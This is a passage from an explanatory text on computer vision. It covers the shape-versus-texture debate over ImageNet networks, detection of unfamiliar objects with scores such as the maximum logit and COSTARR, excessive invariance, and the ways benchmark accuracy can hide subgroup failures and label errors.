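The bigger difficulty is that the two alterations may not be equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the amount of fine variation in an image, and shape by how well its edges matched those of the original. By these measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left only 18% of the shape. If these figures are accurate, the network could lose more accuracy from shuffling even though it relied more on texture.

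However, the two percentages, 52% and 18%, are not on a common scale. The shape measure compares edges at the same positions in both images, so anything that moves the edges lowers it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply reduces the shape scores, although the object is just as easy to recognise. The percentages still give us good reason to doubt that the alterations are equally strong, but we can't use them to work out how much to correct for any difference.

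Gaussian blur, a stronger texture filter that averages neighbouring pixels, left 35% of the measured texture, but it also blurred the edges and left only 66% of the shape. A drop in accuracy after blurring could therefore come from the loss of either texture or shape.

Shuffling also creates straight edges where the pieces meet, which may cause errors even in a network that doesn't rely on how the pieces are arranged. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying the lines between the shuffled pieces onto the unshuffled photograph. The table shows the results for two of the grid sizes they used.

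| Network | 4-by-4 lines only | 4-by-4 shuffled | 8-by-8 lines only | 8-by-8 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Shuffling reduced accuracy more than the lines did in every case, so the lines can't explain the whole effect. But the ResNet-50 with standard training lost 46% of its accuracy from the lines of an 8-by-8 grid alone, about half of the 93% it lost from shuffling. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so sensitivity to unfamiliar edges doesn't account for all of that 46%. Still, it probably explains some of the network's poor result with 36 pieces.

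The ResNet-50's improvement from 28% to 62% may only mean that its newer training procedure prepared it better for the test. That procedure included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation of this general kind resembles shuffling. The improvement doesn't seem to come from tolerating the lines better, because with an 8-by-8 grid the two ResNet-50s did about equally badly with the lines alone and differed clearly only when the pieces were shuffled.

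The comparison with people is easier to interpret because people and networks saw the same altered photographs. When texture was weakened, the share of accuracy that the ResNet-50 with standard training kept was 18 percentage points lower than the share people kept. When shuffling disrupted local shape, the gap was 49 points. People manage much better than this network without whatever information shuffling removes.

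### Two replies and an older view

Jiang and colleagues tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They described every photograph with simple measurements of brightness patterns at several sizes, without using a neural network. For a set of photographs, they then calculated $J$, the spread between the 16 categories divided by the spread within them. Their *Semantic Degradation Index* is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

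An index of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as in the original photographs, and a higher value means the alteration has removed more of what separates them. Jiang and colleagues applied each alteration at many strengths and compared accuracy at similar index values. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur. To weaken shape, they bent the image smoothly instead of shuffling it, because shuffling creates hard borders and mixes the object with its background.

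All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy after blurring than after distortion at similar values of the index. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

The new scale may explain less of the reversal than it seems to, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. Before matching them, they tried one setting of each, and four of the five networks did worse after blurring than after distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy after blurring and 72.3% after distortion. We would need shuffled photographs on the same scale to know whether unequal strength explains the earlier result, but their main comparison doesn't include any.

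The scale could also make either alteration seem more damaging than it is. Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 clean photographs that serve as its reference, using up to 512 numbers per photograph. With so many numbers and so few photographs, the clean categories probably look easier to separate than they are. Some of the harm from blurring may again come from weaker edges. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and photographs they tested.

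Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examine the cue-conflict images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* and find that many don't show both cues clearly. People correctly named the shape in 78% of the images, but the texture in only 42%. With all their classes allowed as answers, convolutional networks' predictions matched the shape 4% of the time on average and the texture 21% of the time, so most matched neither cue.

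The shape-bias formula counts only the answers that match an image's shape or texture, so the score doesn't show how often a network recognises either. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures, without any improvement on shapes.

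Their own test measures shape and texture separately. To test shape, they drew white contours on a black background for ten categories with a distinctive form, such as hourglasses. To test texture, they rearranged small patches from inside the object for ten categories with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. For each image, a network scores 1 if it ranks the correct category first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on, and its final score is the average over all images.

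ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture. On the older cue-conflict images, Kim and colleagues put its preference for texture at 0.77, where 0.5 means no preference. BagNet-9, which can't relate distant details, scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as we would expect, so the test does seem to separate the two cues. But ResNet-50's nearly equal scores come from different categories. They show that it can use either cue when that cue is distinctive, but not which one it would use for a cat.

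Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues' method. When they used it to compare networks with ordinary and shape-focused training, it did not detect the stronger preference for shape that they expected from the shape-focused training. This is a problem for the method only if that training worked as intended, which Kim and colleagues assume. Both groups agree that a standard ResNet-50 does not depend strongly on texture.

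In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Girija (2026) still takes the older view that texture bias is a serious flaw of standard convolutional networks, and adds a penalty during training to suppress it. On images with conflicting cues, this lowered the texture bias of a ResNet-50 from 55.11% to 29.73%. The starting figure is far below the 77.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for the same architecture, so the score evidently depends on other factors too, perhaps the test images or the details of training.

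### Where the two sides agree

Both sides can accept that ImageNet networks usually follow the texture in Geirhos and colleagues' images, while people follow the shape. Burgert and colleagues dispute what this implies about ordinary photographs. Jiang and colleagues, who defend a stronger role for texture, also distinguish which cue a network prefers when cues conflict from its reliance on a cue, and point out that the two results don't contradict each other.

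Neither side claims that the networks have lost all information about shape. Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that a network's inner layers can represent shape even when it doesn't determine the answer, as do Jiang and colleagues. Both sides have also changed a ResNet-50's behaviour through training alone, Geirhos and colleagues with repainted photographs and Burgert and colleagues with a newer procedure. The cues these networks rely on are therefore partly a product of their training and not a fixed property of convolution.

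"Texture" and "local shape" are also closer in meaning than the papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, but allow it to contain small shapes. For instance, they count a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a clear outline. They contrast texture with an object's global shape. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of small parts as local shape. Baker and colleagues had likewise found that networks respond much more to local contours than to the whole form.

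All three groups therefore describe standard ImageNet networks as depending heavily on local evidence, and they differ mainly in what they call it. The leopard-print sofa shows how hard it is to separate texture from local shape. The rings on its fabric form a texture because they repeat across the whole surface, but each ring is also a small shape with its own contour, so either account would predict the answer "jaguar".

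## What happens when an image contains something no training label required?

The leopard-print sofa belonged to one of ImageNet's classes, so one of CaffeNet's possible labels was correct. Other photographs show something outside those classes, such as a newly discovered species, or a familiar object with an unfamiliar part, such as a beagle with a second tail. Softmax still divides all the probability among the known classes, so researchers need another way to detect that something in the image is new.

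### Rejecting an unfamiliar image

*Open-set recognition* is the task of classifying images from known classes while detecting images that belong to none of them. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) define the task so that the network returns its usual class probabilities and a score for whether the image belongs to any known class. An engineer chooses a threshold and rejects images that score below it. This adds a "none of these" output without requiring any pictures of the new classes.

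The standard score is the highest softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues propose using the *maximum logit* instead:

$$S(x) = \max_k z_k$$

A photograph of a beagle might produce logits of 5, 3 and 1, which give a top probability of 0.867. An unfamiliar animal might produce logits of 1, −1 and −3. The top probability is again 0.867 because the differences between the logits are the same, but the maximum logit is 1 instead of 5.

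Researchers usually judge such a score by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen image from a known class scores higher than a randomly chosen one from a new class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that were better at classifying their own classes also tended to be better at detecting new ones, although one might expect their features to suit only the classes they were trained on. Across several small datasets, accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting new ones had a correlation of 0.95. Some of that probably reflects differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to distinguish from new classes. But the pattern also held on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 new classes that resembled the known ones. The correlation there was 0.88 across networks of different designs and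 0.99 among ResNets.

The correlation can be high even if all of these networks detect new classes poorly. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, tested a 34-layer ResNet on the same new classes, and its maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.73. If we pair each new-class image with each known-class image, the new-class image had the higher maximum logit, and so looked more familiar, in more than a quarter of the pairs.

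### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's *familiarity hypothesis* is that the maximum logit falls on images of new objects mainly because features the network has learned are missing, not because the network detects anything new. A logit is a weighted sum of activations, so if a new object activates fewer of the features with positive weights, every class gets a smaller logit, including the highest-scoring one.

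A network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes fits this account. Dietterich and Guyer counted the features with an activation above 1 and found about 10 for images from the six known classes and 6 for images from the other four. Images from the unknown classes had fewer active features at almost every threshold they tried.

The count doesn't show whether the missing features concern the object or its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs from PASCAL, which come with outlines of the objects. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, birds and bicycles, and held out seven others as new classes, including cats, cars and sofas. Then they made a copy of each photograph with the object strongly blurred and the background left sharp. A feature whose activation changed must depend at least partly on the object. The test can miss features that respond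 only to the outline, which the blurring left in place.

Dietterich and Guyer call a feature a *presence* feature if blurring the object lowers its activation on average, and an *absence* feature if blurring raises it. Either kind can have a positive or a negative weight for a class. A feature that responds to floppy ears and raises the dog logit is a positive presence feature, while one that responds to their absence and lowers the dog logit is a negative absence feature. With either feature, the dog logit falls when the ears disappear.

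For each feature $j$, they compared its contribution to the logit of the predicted class $k$ with its average contribution in known images of that class:

$$\delta_j = \overline{w_{kj}h_j} - w_{kj}h_j$$

A positive $\delta_j$ means the feature contributed less than usual and so lowered the logit. For image 838, the new-class photograph with the lowest maximum logit, they added up $\delta_j$ for each kind of feature.

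| Kind of feature | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.050 |

Positive presence features account for 83% of the total reduction of 7.526. This image is the clearest case of novelty in the set, so it may not be typical, but Dietterich and Guyer found that the same kind of feature explained nearly all the variation across the 857 images from new classes. In the images that looked least novel, these features contributed more than in an average known image, as could happen when a network trained on dogs is given an image of a cat.

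The experiment is better evidence that missing features matter than that new ones don't, because Dietterich and Guyer sorted the features by how they responded to known objects. Suppose a wheel detector never responds to dogs but has a negative weight for "dog". If a photograph of a motorbike activates the detector, the dog logit falls because of something present in the image. But blurring a dog doesn't affect the detector, so it belongs to none of the four kinds.

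If the hypothesis is right and the score depends on familiar features, hiding a known object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred known objects with sharp new ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, little better than chance. Training on more classes should make new objects easier to detect, because the network learns more features that a new object can lack. In a test with ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, adding the other 80 classes to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

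The result with blurred objects is a practical problem because a low score can mean either a new object or a poor view of a familiar one. Tematelewo (2024) argues in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* that most vision systems handle only one type of novelty, so a system built to find unusual objects may perform poorly when lighting, viewing angle and occlusion also change.

### Close relatives of known classes

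A new object that shares most of its features with a known class should be especially hard to detect as new. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) call this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained 50-layer ResNets on photographs of 745 bird species, starting from random weights so that no earlier training could have included the new species. For new species in the same genus as a known one, the maximum logit had an AUROC of only 0.68.

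Detection generally became easier as the new species became more distantly related to the known birds, but harder again for the most distant group, plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that the network had already learned features for plants because they often appear in the background of bird photographs. If so, a network can fail to detect an image as new because it shows something that appeared in the training photographs but was never the labelled object.

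The maximum logit was still the best of three scores for close relatives. Its AUROC was 0.70 with groups of five networks, compared with 0.67 for a score based on disagreement between the networks and 0.64 for one based on distance to the nearest training image. Lang and colleagues then changed the training to discourage features shared by related species, which raised a single network's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.70. A later paper, *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy for Fine-Grained Open-Set Detection*, still describes such cases as a fundamental challenge.

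### A familiar object with a strange addition

If the maximum logit falls only when familiar features are missing, it may not fall when an image has all of them and something else as well. Dietterich and Guyer argue that this would happen in a photograph of a known object beside a new one. The known object would activate its usual features and keep the maximum logit high, so the new object would go undetected. They don't test this, but they suggest finding the separate objects first and then scoring each one.

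That remedy wouldn't help with a beagle's second tail, because the tail is part of the same object. The extra tail could even raise the dog's score for "beagle". A ResNet averages each filter's activations over the 49 positions in its final grid, so a filter that detects tails may have a higher average when there are two. If that filter's weight for "beagle" is positive, the higher average raises the beagle logit.

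Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tested whether a separate measure of new features helps with *anomaly detection*, in which a system learns what is normal and has to pick out everything else. Their familiarity score measures the distance between an image's representation and its two nearest neighbours among the normal training images. They added a novelty score, which measures how much of the image the network's calculation leaves unexplained.

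For the novelty score they used a *B-cos* network, whose whole calculation for a given image reduces to one weighted sum of the pixel values. Training encourages the weights in that sum to resemble the parts of the image that affect the output. If $x$ is the image and $\theta(x)$ is the list of weights, the novelty score is

$$G(x) = 1 - \cos(\theta(x), x)$$

A high value means that the weights match the image poorly, so it may contain something the network has no features for.

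Sivaprasad and Fritz report that adding this score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40%. That figure calls for some caution because they describe the same errors as false alarms in parts of the paper, and they set each threshold using the correct answers. Results also varied by class. Performance rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when dogs were normal and wolves were the anomaly, but it stayed at 0.83 for trucks and pickup trucks.

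Their test closest to the two-tailed beagle used MVTec, a collection of photographs of products with small defects. The combined method had an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.864 for an earlier method that judged how familiar the whole image was. But PatchCore, which relies on familiarity alone, reached 0.991. It compares small regions of the image with stored normal ones, so a defect makes its region less familiar even if the rest of the product is perfect. Familiarity can therefore reveal an addition if the method checks each part separately.

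All of these networks were vision transformers or other systems adapted to anomaly detection, so we can't infer from the results how an ordinary ImageNet ResNet would respond to a second tail. Researchers have asked vision-language models to count the legs of an animal shown with an extra one, but a classifier has no output for the number of legs.

### Different pictures with the same logits

An image's content can change substantially without affecting the class scores. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses the term *excessive invariance* when a network's output stays the same after a change that should alter it. This is the opposite of the better-known adversarial example, in which a tiny change that shouldn't matter alters the output.

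They demonstrated it with an invertible network, which can run backwards from its outputs to the exact image that produced them. Such a network needs as many outputs as the image has numbers, which would be 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier uses 1,000 of the outputs as logits, $z_s$, and ignores the rest, $z_n$. Jacobsen and colleagues took the logits from image A and the ignored outputs from image B, then ran the network backwards:

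$$x' = F^{-1}(z_s^A, z_n^B)$$

The new image had exactly the same 1,000 logits as image A but looked like image B. The researchers could give an image almost any content without changing any class probability. The network was a reasonably good classifier, with a top-1 error of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 24.7% for a 50-layer ResNet.

Any network that reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 must give many different images the same logits. Surprisingly, some of these images look close to natural photographs of different things. Jacobsen and colleagues also showed that this isn't limited to invertible networks. They adjusted images step by step until a 152-layer ResNet gave them nearly the same logits as an unrelated photograph, and again the contents could be completely different. But they constructed all these images, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary photographs have this problem.

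The invertible network also lets us test whether the ignored content was lost or unused. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the outputs that the original handwritten-digit classifier ignored. It misread 0.34% of the test digits, while the original, using the logits, misread 0.39%. The ignored outputs identified the digit just as well as the logits, so their information was clearly unused. However, an invertible network cannot lose information about its input. An ordinary ResNet can, so the same test might fail there.

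Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, which doesn't reward a network for using further evidence once it can predict the label. They changed the loss to also train the network to keep the second classifier from identifying the digit from the ignored outputs. That classifier's error rose to 27.7%, still far better than guessing, while the main classifier's error stayed at about 0.4%.

The new loss also reduced reliance on a shortcut. In another experiment, the researchers added to each training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class, then left that pixel out of the test digits. An ordinary ResNet made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits. The invertible network misclassified 57.1% with ordinary cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new loss.

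Training a network to resist tiny adversarial changes doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained this way were more likely than undefended ones to keep the same answer when the correct answer had changed.

### Evidence hidden by small weights

The penultimate representation $h$ can change in many directions without affecting any logit. A new feature that changes $h$ only in these directions has no effect on the maximum logit, but a score computed from $h$ itself could detect it.

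Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, base their method on a similar idea, which they call the *attenuation hypothesis*. To tell its classes apart, a network learns small weights for features that a given class doesn't need. These weights also suppress evidence that an image doesn't belong to the class. COSTARR therefore combines the features before and after the network multiplies them by the weights. For the class $k$ with the highest logit, it forms the list

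$$c_k = [\,h,\; h \odot w_k\,]$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying each feature by its own weight without adding up the results. It then compares this list with $\bar c_k$, the average for correctly classified training images of the class:

$$S = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(c_k, \bar c_k)\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network has three features, for floppy ears, tails and wheels, and an average beagle gives them the values 3, 2 and 0. The weights for "beagle" are 1, 1 and 0, so the logit is 5. In a photograph of a beagle in a dog wheelchair, the value for wheels rises to 4. The beagle logit is still 5, so unless another class overtakes it, the maximum logit gives no sign of the wheelchair. If we set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the logit, COSTARR's score falls from 0.50 to 0.45, because the first half of the list has changed.

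Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on ImageNet, using the NINCO collection and plant images from the iNaturalist website as the new images. NINCO's creators designed it to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes, after finding that more than 40% of the new ImageNet images introduced by Vaze and colleagues, and also used by Dietterich and Guyer, overlapped with the known classes. Some apparent failures in those earlier tests may therefore have been correct recognitions.

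The table shows the share of known images that a method both accepts and classifies correctly, averaged over all rates at which it wrongly accepts new images.

| Score | ResNet-50, plants | ResNet-50, NINCO | ConvNeXtV2, plants | ConvNeXtV2, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.682 | 0.625 | 0.794 | 0.735 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.720 | 0.664 | 0.810 | 0.754 |
| Features before weighting only | 0.746 | 0.681 | 0.835 | 0.773 |
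| Features after weighting only | 0.426 | 0.365 | 0.834 | 0.772 |
| COSTARR | 0.773 | 0.699 | 0.838 | 0.782 |

The maximum logit did worse than the softmax probability here, although Dietterich and Guyer found it slightly better. The two results aren't directly comparable because the evaluation measure used here also depends on classifying the known images correctly.

For both networks, comparing the unweighted features with class averages worked better than using the maximum logit, so the penultimate layer contained evidence of novelty that the maximum logit didn't use. It is less clear how much of this evidence came from suppressed features. In ConvNeXtV2, the weighted features alone did almost as well, so most of the gain over the maximum logit seems to come from the comparison with class averages. In ResNet-50, the weighted features alone did very badly, but that version of the method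 also used them to choose the class, so some of the loss may come from misclassified known images.

These results suggest that networks can preserve at least some of what is new in an image. A network trained on 1,000 classes has features for wheels, leaves and much else that it can reuse for a new object, and Hermann and Lampinen found that even random filters preserve a lot of an image. Dietterich and Guyer lean towards the view that networks lose whatever is new. They compare networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper, which grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines and were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. A network could still lose a new feature if detecting it requires a distinction that none of its filters makes.

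Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on whole new categories, but COSTARR, too, might miss a second tail. If the value for tails rises from 2 to 4 in the three-feature example, the beagle logit rises to 7 and COSTARR's score rises from 0.50 to 0.68, so both methods rate the two-tailed dog as more typical than an ordinary beagle. The number of tails is still easy to read from $h$, and a probe trained on dogs with one and two tails would detect the second tail.

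## How can high benchmark accuracy hide these failures?

If a network labels a two-tailed beagle "beagle", an ImageNet test counts the answer as correct, whether the network lost the second tail, kept it without using it, or treated it as extra evidence for the breed. A high score can also hide failures that do produce wrong answers, if the test set contains few of the photographs that cause them or if its labels are misleading.

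### Identical answers, different contents

A test compares a network's answers with the labels and never examines the representation behind them. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, worked out exactly what this leaves open. Write $h$ for the part of the network that turns an image $x$ into a representation and $c$ for the output layer, so that the network's answer is $c(h(x))$. Now add any further fact about the image, $q(x)$, to the representation, and let the new output layer ignore it:

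$$h^q(x) = (h(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u)$$

The two networks give the same answer for every possible image, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. But a probe can read $q$ perfectly from the second one.

Sevetlidis tried this with CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. An 18-layer ResNet trained to detect smiles classified 92.99% of the test photographs correctly. Sevetlidis then added the labels for the other 39 attributes, one at a time, to the network's 512-number representation. The network's answers about smiling never changed, but a linear probe's AUROC for the added attribute rose to 1.000 every time, including for "big lips", where it had been 0.680.

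This outcome was guaranteed, because Sevetlidis copied human annotations into the representation. The experiment illustrates a mathematical point but doesn't show how often trained networks carry unused information. The probe's scores before the change are more informative. It could already detect eyeglasses with an AUROC of 0.973 from the representation of a network trained only on smiles, although that network had started from ImageNet weights, which may explain much of the result.

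In this paper, a *fiber* is the set of all pairs of representation and output layer that give the same answers. The fiber criterion is that a model's answers can settle a question about its representation only if that question has the same answer for every pair in the fiber. If we allow only output layers that never give the same output for two different representations, then unchanged answers prove an unchanged representation. The 50-layer ResNet's output layer can give the same output for different representations, because at least 1,049 directions in its penultimate layer have no effect on the class probabilities.

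If a network's class probabilities change when we mirror a photograph of a beagle, it must represent the two versions differently. But if the probabilities stay the same, the network may no longer represent which way the dog is facing, or it may represent the direction without using it to classify the image.

### A test set with the same habits

Researchers usually collect one large set of images and keep some for testing, so the test images have the same accidental patterns as the training images.

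Suppose a collection has equal numbers of beagles and basset hounds, and 90% of the beagles but only 10% of the basset hounds wear red leads. A network that classifies dogs only by whether they wear a red lead will be right on 90% of test photographs from that collection. If half of each breed wore red leads in the test photographs, it would be right on 50%.

ImageNet's training and validation photographs were collected by the same procedure. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had people record how 16 factors, including pose, background and lighting, varied in all 50,000 validation photographs and 12,000 of the training ones. The two sets had similar distributions. A validation score is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well a network will do on more photographs of the same kind, but it may be a poor estimate for photographs taken by other people for other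 purposes.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues of systems for detecting COVID-19 in medical images. The systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease, so they looked accurate until DeGrave's team tested them on images from new hospitals.

### What an average leaves out

Even if the test set does include photographs on which a shortcut fails, there may be too few of them to affect the score much. Suppose a network is right on 98% of ordinary photographs, which make up 95% of the test set, and on 40% of the unusual ones, which make up the other 5%. Its accuracy is

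$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 95.1\%$$

A network that correctly classifies 95% of both the usual and the unusual photographs scores 95.0% on the benchmark. A second network that gets most of the unusual photographs wrong can still score higher, and anyone choosing by benchmark accuracy would then pick it.

We can also work out how badly a group could be doing. If $A$ is the overall accuracy and a group makes up a share $s$ of the test set, its accuracy $A_g$ must satisfy

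$$A_g \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{s}$$

because the group can't have more errors than the whole set. With an overall accuracy of 95.1%, a group that makes up half the photographs must have an accuracy of at least 90.2%. A group that makes up 5% could have an accuracy of only 2%.

In 2020, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging and called it *hidden stratification*. One of their examples was a network for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays showing the condition also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 when the positive cases had a drain and 0.77 when they didn't. A diagnosis matters most for patients without a drain, since doctors have usually already recognised the condition in patients who have one.

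The researchers found this gap because a radiologist went back and labelled the drains. Without labels showing which images have a property, nobody can calculate the accuracy for those images separately.

### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so repeating it produces a different network each time. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many networks that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. In one of their experiments, ImageNet networks that differed only in the random seed had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs but varied much more on some kinds of damaged images, such as pixelated ones.

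The same thing happened when Sevetlidis trained 18-layer ResNets on Waterbirds, a dataset where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The table compares standard training with three methods that constrain the representation. Two use a bottleneck to limit how much information it can hold, and the third penalises changes in the representation when the image is randomly altered. Each figure is an average over ten runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation between runs where given. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

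| Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group | Probe accuracy for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.7% ± 1.4 | 59.0% ± 11.7 | 88.7% |
| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% ± 1.2 | 55.2% ± 8.4 | 82.1% |
| Information bottleneck | 88.8% ± 1.0 | 54.5% ± 7.8 | 85.5% |
| Penalty for changes | 89.0% ± 1.3 | 63.1% ± 11.9 | 89.3% |

Repeated runs of standard training differed little in overall accuracy but a lot in worst-group accuracy. Someone who trained this network once and saw an overall accuracy of about 88% couldn't tell whether its worst-group accuracy was closer to 50% or 70%.

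The last column shows why probes shouldn't be used as a substitute for measuring accuracy on the worst group. Both bottlenecks made the background harder for a probe to read, but worst-group accuracy was no better than with standard training. Most of the differences between methods in that column are smaller than the spread between runs of a single method, so we shouldn't rank the methods by them. The results do show that a network can still be misled by a background after some of the information about it has been removed.

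### When the label is the problem

Accuracy also depends on the labels being right. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. Tsipras and colleagues had people annotate 10,000 validation photographs in more detail and found that 2,156 of them showed objects from at least two ImageNet classes. A network that correctly names an object other than the labeled one is marked wrong. Accuracy on these photographs was more than 10% lower than on the rest, but the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture.

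Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set on a larger scale. They used a group of networks to suggest labels for each photograph. If the networks all agreed with the original label, they kept it. Otherwise, five people judged the suggested labels. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. About 29% of the photographs they re-annotated either had several objects or belonged to a class with a synonym elsewhere in the list, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

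The new labels made it possible to calculate how well a network could do without guessing which of several objects the original label was likely to name. For example, more than three quarters of the photographs in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A network that recognised every object perfectly and then named one at random would match the original label only 29.9% of the time. VGG16, from 2014, matched it 60.0% of the time, and two of the best networks of 2020 reached 71.1%.

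Beyer and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned which of several correct names ImageNet was likely to use. The networks may have learned differences in framing between the photographs returned by searches for "desktop computer" and "monitor". If so, an unlabelled property of the photographs raised the score without making the networks better at recognising computers.

The networks may match the original labels partly because both usually name the most prominent object, but this more innocent explanation can't account for everything. Tsipras and colleagues asked people to pick the main object in photographs with several objects, and in nearly a third of these photographs people's choice differed from the ImageNet label. The networks still predicted the ImageNet label well on the photographs where the two differed.

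As networks became more accurate, gains on the original labels also came with smaller gains on the new labels. An extra percentage point on the original labels came with about 0.86 points on the new labels among the less accurate half of the networks in the study, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. The best networks' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did.

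In other cases the labels make a network look worse than it is. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a vision transformer with 3 billion weights made on 20,000 validation photographs with multiple labels. The network had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% on the original labels. Five reviewers decided that in nearly half of the 676 cases the network was right, the label was wrong or the case was unclear.

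About 40% of the remaining mistakes, or roughly 150, were major errors that would be obvious to a person. The reviewers also sorted the mistakes by type. In 13.8% of them, the network seemed to have relied on misleading surroundings. One photograph showed a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer, and the network labeled it "desktop computer". Another 14.3% involved an object that resembled an ImageNet class without belonging to it, such as a chinchilla that the network labeled a hamster.

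These failures are of the kinds described in earlier sections, and they occurred in a network with close to 98% accuracy on the corrected labels. Vasudevan and colleagues published a separate test of 68 photographs on which several top networks made major errors. Getting all 68 right would raise a network's accuracy on the full set of 20,000 by about a third of a percentage point.

### A second ImageNet test set

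The most direct way to check a benchmark score is to build a new test set the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that was also a source for the original. They chose photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals and gave paid workers the same instructions. Every network did worse on the new photographs, generally by 11 to 14 percentage points.

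| Network | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% |
| PNASNet-5 Large | 82.9% | 72.2% |

One possible cause is that researchers had spent years adjusting their networks to the original test photographs. Later networks should then have gained less on the new photographs than on the old. In fact, the accuracies fitted a straight line:

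$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A classifier that scored one point higher on the original photographs tended to score slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to the new photographs, which seem to have been slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, those that a large share of workers agreed showed the class, the scores returned almost exactly to their original level. Beyer and colleagues cite later work that traces the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication selected its photographs.

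A change in the selection of photographs that people would hardly notice lowered the networks' accuracy by about as much as it had risen in several years. The experiment doesn't show which property of the photographs was responsible.

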